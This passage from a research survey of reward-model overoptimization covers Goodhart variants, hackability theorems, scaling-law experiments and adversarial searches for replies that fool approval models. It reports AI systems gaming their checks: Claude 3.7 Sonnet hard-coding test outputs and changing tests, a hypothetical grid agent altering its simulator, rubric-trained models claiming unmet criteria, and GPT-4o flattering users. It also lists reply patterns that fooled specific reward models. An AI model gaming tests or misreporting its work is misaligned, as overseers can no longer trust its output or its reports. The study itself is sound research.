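
The missing 0.1% in the last row is almost entirely the chance that an ordinary action scores above 8 and beats the rare one. The approval model is the same in every row. Actual approval peaks at about 1.7 with around 200 candidates and then falls sharply, while predicted approval keeps rising. Experiments with real approval models have produced curves of this general shape.

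An agent that samples actions as humans do corresponds to the row with one candidate. Like the humans, it takes the rare action about once in 10,000 decisions, but it misses the gain of 1.7 from a moderate search.

A more reliable approval model lowers the risk of a misjudged action, but searching over more candidates can cancel the gain. If a fraction f of candidates are bad actions that the model wrongly scores highly, the chance that at least one appears among n draws is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When f is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−fn), so the risk depends almost entirely on the product fn. If developers make these actions ten times rarer, an agent that draws ten times as many candidates faces about the same risk as before.

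Ordinary tests of the approval model would also miss the problem. The rare action raises the average squared error across random candidates from 1.00 to 1.03, and it would lower the share of random pairs ranked correctly from 75% to 74.98%. Yet an agent that draws 100,000 candidates ends up with −10 when a perfect model would have led it to about 4.4, a shortfall (or *regret*) of more than 14 points. The tests miss this because they average over the actions that the reference policy usually produces, while the search tends to select the few that the model overestimates most.

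The example depends on numbers chosen to make the point, but a similar reversal can happen without a separate class of bad actions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. It finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are much more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Whether real approval models have such errors has to be tested, and the answer also affects how well a KL penalty can work.

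### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this result.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise, as in the example with 1,000 ordinary actions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the top of its range.

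*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when extreme scores come from conditions in which the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds. In the rare-action example, a higher score means a higher expected value among ordinary actions, but an action that scores 8 almost always has a value of −10. The relationship can fail because the model is too simple and fits well only in the range where it was trained. It can also fail because things work differently outside that range, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can measure and the readings come out too low.

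The Bayesian shrinkage formula reduces the rare action's score of 8 to an expected value of 4, but the action still ranks first. To treat a score of 8 as a warning, an agent would need to know in advance about this rare kind of action and how it fails. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate. It adds that "typical" outputs avoid the extremal kind. The statistical case for imitators is that they produce typical human actions.

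*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that was only correlated with the goal. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so an approval model learns to reward length. Selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better. In the numerical example, padding a reply might raise its score from 1 to 3 while its true value stayed at 1. Tampering with a stored rating is also causal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to a teacher changing a pupil's grade without teaching anything.

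*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. In the numerical example, the bad action appears once in 10,000 candidates only because nobody is trying to produce it. An advertiser who discovered which wording scores 8 could plant it in web pages that the agent quotes, and the bad action might then appear in one candidate in ten. The policy could also be the adversary if it had goals of its own and understood the approval model. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models in their experiments to be capable of this, and warned that their measured scaling laws might not hold for models that are.

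Despite the similar name, an adversarial action does not require adversarial Goodhart, since a blind search is enough to find the rare action.

### When a proxy can be safe to optimize

In the theoretical literature, an approval model is a *proxy* for the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe no matter how the agent raises its proxy score. They call a proxy *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

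In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives points only for the attic. It then scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, and the worst the robot can do is ignore the kitchen.

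That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 with the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 with the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose from all policies that assign probabilities to actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward ranks them all equally. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends on the current state and action. It still holds if the agent can choose only from near-optimal policies, or only from nearly deterministic ones. For a finite list of policies, they prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026)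 corrects this second result, which fails in the special case where the policies' behaviour varies along a single line.

The theorem is strong because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversal is tiny, or if the true reward favours some brilliant policy that the agent would never have found. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", but still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers should check the resulting policy before deploying it. They list imitation learning among the possible alternatives.

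*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a less strict definition. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition fits the argument about adversarial actions much better than Skalse and colleagues' does. With normally distributed errors, the approval model is hackable by Skalse's definition but not by Laidlaw's, because the highest-scored action beats a random one. With the rare action added, it is hackable by both definitions, although its correlation with the true values only falls from 0.71 to 0.70.

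*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the strict definition to learned models of how the world responds to an agent's actions. It proves that these models will also rank some pairs of policies wrongly unless they rank all of them correctly or treat all of them as equal. It also limits how bad the reversals can be, but the limit loosens quickly as the agent plans further ahead. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 point and the model's predictions are off by at most 1% at each step. Over an effective horizon of 10 steps, a simplified form of the bound rules out reversals of more than 1 point out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, it allows reversals of the full 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. An approval maximizer that plans with a learned world model could therefore choose a bad plan even if its approval model were perfect.

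### How much information a safe objective needs

None of these results shows that the chosen action will be catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove something closer to that. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy for how good *outcomes* are. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between two baselines. One is the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The other is the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be much worse because the robot would rearrange the world into something nobody wanted.

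One example is a coding agent that looks after an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a major blackout, and an incompetent agent could not have got them accepted.

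Their main theorem gives the least information about human preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1 / a) × KL(threshold ‖ arbitrary objective)

Here a is the highest chance that a capable agent can bring about any single outcome, where each outcome's chance is averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The KL term treats the two values as the probabilities of two biased coins, with a small allowance for variation in the second. Dividing by a makes the requirement much larger, because the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one will probably be attainable.

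The bound depends heavily on its inputs. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.001 for the arbitrary objective, the KL term is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they suggest that specifying even one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

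The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the others. Learned approval models are useful because this assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with equal values within each group and independent values between groups. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that this may be no easier than reaching a single outcome, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. If the agent needs only one attainable outcome in a group, larger groups should be easier to reach and the bound should fall.

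The theorem also may not cover approval maximizers, because it applies to objectives that depend only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as imitation. Christiano's overseer also rates actions. If the ratings reflect the results the overseer expects, much of the worry still applies, but the proof does not. The theorem's exclusion of imitation also does not prove that imitation is safe.

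Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits designers can convey, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimization does better than the uninformed baseline. The table above shows the same pattern, with actual approval rising and then falling. But the theorem proves only that a suitable combination exists, and it doesn't tell designers how to find the point where they should stop optimizing. The negative results also assume that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, so they do not rule out safety for an agent that keeps learning what people want.

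### Errors that do no harm

Only some errors in an approval model are dangerous. An error that makes a good action look bad may lead the agent to miss an opportunity, but it cannot cause the agent to choose a terrible action. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studied which errors matter under policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. These methods make an output more likely when its score is above the policy's current average, and the strength of the push is also proportional to how likely the output already is.

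Errors on poorly scored outputs are therefore usually harmless. If an output scores below the average at the start of training, the policy will generally move away from it, so the size of the error makes little difference unless the output really was the best. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect for a while. In policy-gradient training, an action with a probability of 0.0001 starts with very little influence, however high its score, whereas in best-of-n a rare action with the highest score wins if it is drawn even once.

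Shang and colleagues prove this for a fixed training time (roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), and the protection weakens quickly as that time grows. With scores between −1 and 1, the largest possible error, and features of length 1, their bound guarantees that the trained policy stays within 1% of the one that true rewards would have produced if the misjudged outputs start with a combined probability below about one in 2 million for a training time of 1, or one in 48 billion for a training time of 2. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so errors may stay harmless for much longer in practice. But the bound guarantees nothing about an action that humans take once in 10,000 tries, and a run of a million sampled replies would include such an action about 100 times even if its probability never rose.

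Some errors in the proxy reward even help training. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and everything else has −1, and the policy is much more likely to produce the mediocre output than the best one. Training on the true rewards first concentrates nearly all the probability on the mediocre output and then stalls. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 prevents this, and the policy moves directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long. The same mechanism can also do harm, because a bad output with a mediocre score can stall training even if its score is too low for the policy to settle on it in the end.

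The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single request and exact gradients, so Shang and colleagues also tested the ideas on language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to write replies that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving a point only for meeting both could lead it to learn both.

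They also trained four language models against 13 approval models each, using another approval model to stand in for the truth. The usual measure of an approval model's quality is how often it ranks pairs of replies correctly. Ignoring errors on low-scoring replies usually made this measure better at predicting which approval model would give the best results. Giving less weight to improbable replies did not consistently help, even though the theory suggests that errors on them matter less. The measures' correlations with the trained models' actual improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

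## Experiments in which predicted approval rises while actual approval falls

The bad action that appeared once in 10,000 candidates was a hypothetical example. To find out whether trained approval models make errors that serious, experimenters need to compare a model's scores with ratings of the same actions that don't depend on that model. They have taken these independent ratings from game scores, paid raters, larger models and the state of a simulator.

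### Early evidence from games and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They used a reward model learned from people's choices between short video clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

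Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons and updating the reward model throughout training, because the agents' behaviour kept changing. In one test they collected all the comparisons at the start and took the labels from the true score, so a rater's poor judgement could not explain the result. The agents did badly because the reward model had captured only part of what the true score rewarded. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played endless rallies of the same strokes.

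*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used human raters to measure the decline in actual approval. Researchers at OpenAI began with a language model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. They then optimized several policies to different degrees against an early version of the reward model and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the users' own.

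A little optimization made people like the policy's summaries more. With further optimization, predicted preference kept rising while actual preference fell, and eventually the model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. The most heavily optimized summaries were long and full of odd phrasing, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

Before that point, optimization clearly helped. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an article about the same project, reports that raters scored a 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries of news articles above human-written ones, after an adjustment for length. There would be no reason to expect an imitator trained on those human summaries to score higher than they did.

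Some failures in this early work may have come from the raters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI project, policies trained with 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant opening lines. The labelers rated these summaries very highly, possibly because they relied on simple heuristics. If so, the reward model predicted their ratings correctly, and a more accurate model would have rewarded the copying just as much.

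### A gold model in place of the overseer

Tracing a curve of actual approval takes far more ratings than most researchers can buy from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold model*, as the overseer. It came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

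The reference policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter language model trained on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO and scored the results with the gold model. They set the reference policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1. As optimization increased, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

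One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which reply a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of candidates grew.

| n | Reply with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
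| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The system gave the right answer with ten candidates, but with a hundred it chose the tornado. This is an adversarial action in the sense used here, because the proxy rated it far above the sponge and the gold model rated it far below. Scores for a single question change abruptly like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

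### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the average gold score well if they measured distance by the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL(policy ‖ reference):

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the reference policy. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α is the rate of improvement before the proxy's worst errors matter, and β is the rate at which those errors cancel the improvement.

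Actual approval peaks at the distance d where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βe^(α/β − 1).

For a hypothetical proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25, actual approval under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates.

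| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, a developer who draws 22,000 candidates does no better than one who draws six. But the system becomes worse than the imitator it started from only after more than 24 million draws. So a fall in actual approval from its peak is much weaker evidence against approval maximizers than a fall below the imitator's level (zero), which would mean the developers should have left the imitator alone.

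Under the best-of-n law, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, whatever the coefficients. Under the reinforcement learning law, it returns to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, the reinforcement learning gain peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats. Reinforcement learning can reach such distances, but best-of-n would need an impossible number of samples.

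Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and the law still fit when they checked it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold near the start of training. Both laws are fits to data without a derivation, and neither describes the proxy's own score, for which Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula.

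Errors like those in the earlier example with 1,000 ordinary actions cannot explain the decline, because searching harder never lowers actual approval when those are the only errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, which arise when the search reaches replies unlike the proxy's training data.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies could be optimized further before actual approval began to fall. Under best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, while β fell as size grew. Halving β from 0.25 to 0.125 in the invented best-of-n proxy would double its peak gain to 2 and move the peak from 147 candidates to 24 million.

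Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Proxies with equal losses on the test set seemed to withstand optimization about equally well, though Gao and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

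When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters, gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising, since Turner expects a more capable agent to find more of its grader's errors. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it may only be a better model of the human demonstrations. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was planning how to raise its score. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents did exploit faulty rewards more, and that in some environments their behaviour changed suddenly.

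Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so a nat of divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

At any given divergence, a policy trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one but the same gold score. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A later section examines why such penalties can fail.

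They also used the reinforcement learning law to estimate what fresh labels would be worth. Suppose developers collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy k times, and the policy covers a distance d/k in each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The extra term is the benefit of retraining. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.36 to about 3.2. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the law does not hold at short distances. It does agree with the Pong result, where agents went wrong after the comparisons stopped.

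### How many comparisons an approval model needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had measured but not expressed as a formula. They begin with a simplified problem in which every possible reply has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all replies suit any given request. The developers have M comparisons and may move the policy at most K nats from the reference policy.

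M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data contain no information about the rest. At best, then, the policy can choose the most valuable of the roughly 2pM suitable replies that appear in the data. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N). The KL limit has a similar effect, because a policy within K nats of the reference can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K draws. Together these give

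gain in actual approval ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of useful data, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. Adding data helps slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by 40%, and another 40% or so would take about 90 billion comparisons.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The reference policy wrote 8,192 replies to each of 128 new requests. The researchers recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192.

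With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line in M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes it from √(ln M). When noise had changed a third of the smallest proxy's labels, ln M fitted slightly better. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better.

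The theorem limits how much actual approval can rise but does not imply that it will fall. To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that gives each reply its expected value given the comparisons. Predicted and actual approval then agree on average, however strongly the policy is optimized. An approval model with such estimates would eventually stop helping, but it would not lead the policy to replies worse than average. Actual approval falls in experiments because the proxies give high scores to replies they have too little data to score accurately.

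### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model's scores are treated as correct by definition, even when they are wrong. In the riddle example, Gao and colleagues' gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge, which was the correct answer, 0.48. By those scores, the search with 30,000 candidates recovered from its mistake, but a human overseer would probably say that it went from one wrong answer to another.

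The gold model and the proxies may also share blind spots, since all of them used the GPT-3 architecture in Gao's experiments. If both models score the same kind of nonsense highly, the experiment counts it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to human raters. This problem probably gets worse as the policy moves further from human text, because the gold model is then off-distribution too. The results are therefore probably least reliable at the far end of the curve, where the argument about adversarial actions matters most.

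A gold score also does not measure harm. The tornado reply scored −0.34, which means it is somewhat worse than an average reply, and a reply that led someone to injure themselves might get a similar score. The set-up leaves out raters' mistakes and, as Gao and colleagues warned, policies that can work out how the proxy scores replies.

### Training without a separate approval model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), even though DPO involves no separate approval model and no search for high-scoring replies. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 stood in for the overseer and judged how often each policy's summary beat the human-written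 one.

For each method, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. Policies with loose KL limits often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest declined little or not at all under IPO. Gao's reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the result is not strong evidence for his formula.

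Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose a request has three possible replies, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. The only data are two comparisons, in which one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when the two are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.1% each and C 99.8%, even though nobody has rated C.

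The effect also appeared in a small decision problem with one recorded preference between two sequences. All three methods made both sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

These results complicate the premise about search, because training can shift the policy towards an overrated reply without any search for one, if the comparisons neither support nor rule out that reply. DPO is still not an imitator, since it learns from which reply people preferred and is not trained to keep producing recorded replies at their usual rate.

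### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In simulated robotics, researchers can get an exact record of what happened from the simulator, so they don't need a second learned judge. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The approval model, Robometer, estimated the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction.

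The initial policy, which had learned without an approval model, opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it opened the upper drawer and failed the task. Training against Robometer raised both rates, while training on the simulator's record of task completion raised only the rate of opening the correct drawer.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
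|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 (within the margin of error) |

Whether actual approval fell depends on how bad the overseer considers choosing the wrong drawer. If it is no worse than doing nothing, the robot improved. If it is as bad as a success is good, the extra mistakes slightly outweigh the extra successes. In either case, a developer tracking only the success rate would have seen steady progress.

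The approval model, Robometer, also did well on the usual test. It scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognize. Given a success and a wrong-drawer failure, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. The average was 0.32 for all attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, so both outcomes became more common and attempts that achieved little became less common. Wrong-drawer failures could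 therefore increase without Robometer scoring them above successes.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the decoy more often. Training raised the rate of that mistake from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked and eliminated the mistake in the other two.

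After transfer to a physical robot, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained against Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on true completion.

Stronger optimization produced the more familiar pattern, in which predicted approval rises while actual approval falls. In one set-up, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, which determined the robot's movements. In two training runs, the policy came to favor the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and the success rate fell in both runs.

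The robot often opened the wrong drawer even before training, and training made this mistake more common. This fits the expectation that reinforcement learning will first find errors that are easy to reach from the initial policy. It also means that the initial policy was less prone to the mistake but did not rule it out.

### Apologies, padding and claims of success

The language model replies that approval models overrate are often dull. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy produced more and more such replies until training collapsed. The paper presents this as a single illustration without measurements, so it shows how such a failure can happen but not how often.

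*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of overoptimized replies that are too cautious or too long, much like the imagined page of disclaimers about the South African president. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a best-of-n candidate that got a math problem wrong and ignored the required format. This long, step-by-step reply scored at the 99.8th percentile of all the replies the reward model had scored.

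Some replies can earn approval by claiming to be good. In *rubric-based* training, a language model grades each reply against a list of criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that the models being trained increasingly claimed to have met the criteria when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and that the grader could reward them for it. At one late stage of training, the average score of 4,096 replies was 0.83. For 41% of requests, all eight replies received full marks, so their scores could no longer be used to tell good replies from bad ones. The researchers flagged 3,082 of the 4,096 replies and had a model regrade them with instructions not to give credit for claims alone, which lowered the average.

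In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that large models often fail by producing outputs that look good to the evaluator but do not achieve what the developers wanted, and rarely by collapsing completely. If they are right, the apologies were unusually easy to recognize as a failure.

### Failures in released systems

Developers have reported similar problems in released models. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes made programs return the values that tests expected instead of solving the problem, and sometimes changed the tests. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The model probably exploited an automatic check, so the case does not show a learned approval model wrongly predicting what people would approve, but a programmer who read the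 code would still have rejected it.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

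The failure arose at least partly from what raters liked. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, so a model that learned to predict a thumbs-up for flattery may have been correct. Predicted and actual approval may therefore have risen together if the overseer is the user at that moment, but the flattering replies were badly overrated if the overseer is OpenAI or the same user a week later. OpenAI did not publish the reward scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether training also pushed the flattery beyond what users enjoyed. To the extent that users did enjoy it, a more accurate model of their thumbs-up ratings would not have prevented the failure.

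## Inputs built to fool approval models, and attempts at repair

GPT-4o learned to flatter its users during ordinary training, when nobody was looking for that flaw. Other researchers look for such flaws deliberately, by searching for replies that an approval model greatly overrates. People who argue against approval maximizers tend to conflate the claim that badly misjudged actions exist with the claim that ordinary optimization finds them. A deliberate search can prove only the first claim, because an agent trained in the usual way might never find those actions.

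### Searching for replies that divide two approval models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write replies that fool a target approval model. Paying people to judge whether each reply is really bad would cost too much, so the method, Adv-RM, uses a second approval model as a rough judge. The language model gets the most reward for a reply that the target model scores above the reference policy's average and the second model scores very low. When two approval models disagree that sharply, the reply is probably unlike their training data, and Bukharin and colleagues expect most such replies to be poor.

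The first experiment used a gold model in place of the overseer. An attack met the strict criterion only if the target approval model scored the reply above average and the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below average. The search met this criterion on all 128 test prompts. An ordinary policy, trained against the same approval model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, met it on 1.3% of prompts.

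They then attacked three leading approval models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, using a policy that started from an 8-billion-parameter model. Here an attack succeeded if the target rated one reply higher and the judge chose the other. Four annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them. Two large language models also served as judges.

| Target model | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Over-optimized ordinary policy, judged by people |
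|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Llama 405B counted oddly few failures for the 70-billion-parameter target, 24% compared with the 83% that people counted. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may fool model judges too. The judge and the target are both Llama models, so they may be fooled by the same inputs. If they are, an experiment that used Llama 405B as its gold model would have missed most of the failures that people saw.

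The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the user's request. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to text without punctuation. Attacks built for one model transferred weakly to another in tests with the Skywork model, and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

On the second claim, Bukharin and colleagues found that over-optimized replies from the ordinary policies were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Even the 18–24% in the last column probably overstates the problem, because it counts every disagreement between the target and the annotators, including routine mistakes about two decent replies. The search also depended on careful weighting of the two approval models' scores. With equal weights, its strict success rate on training prompts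 fell from 93% to 16%.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

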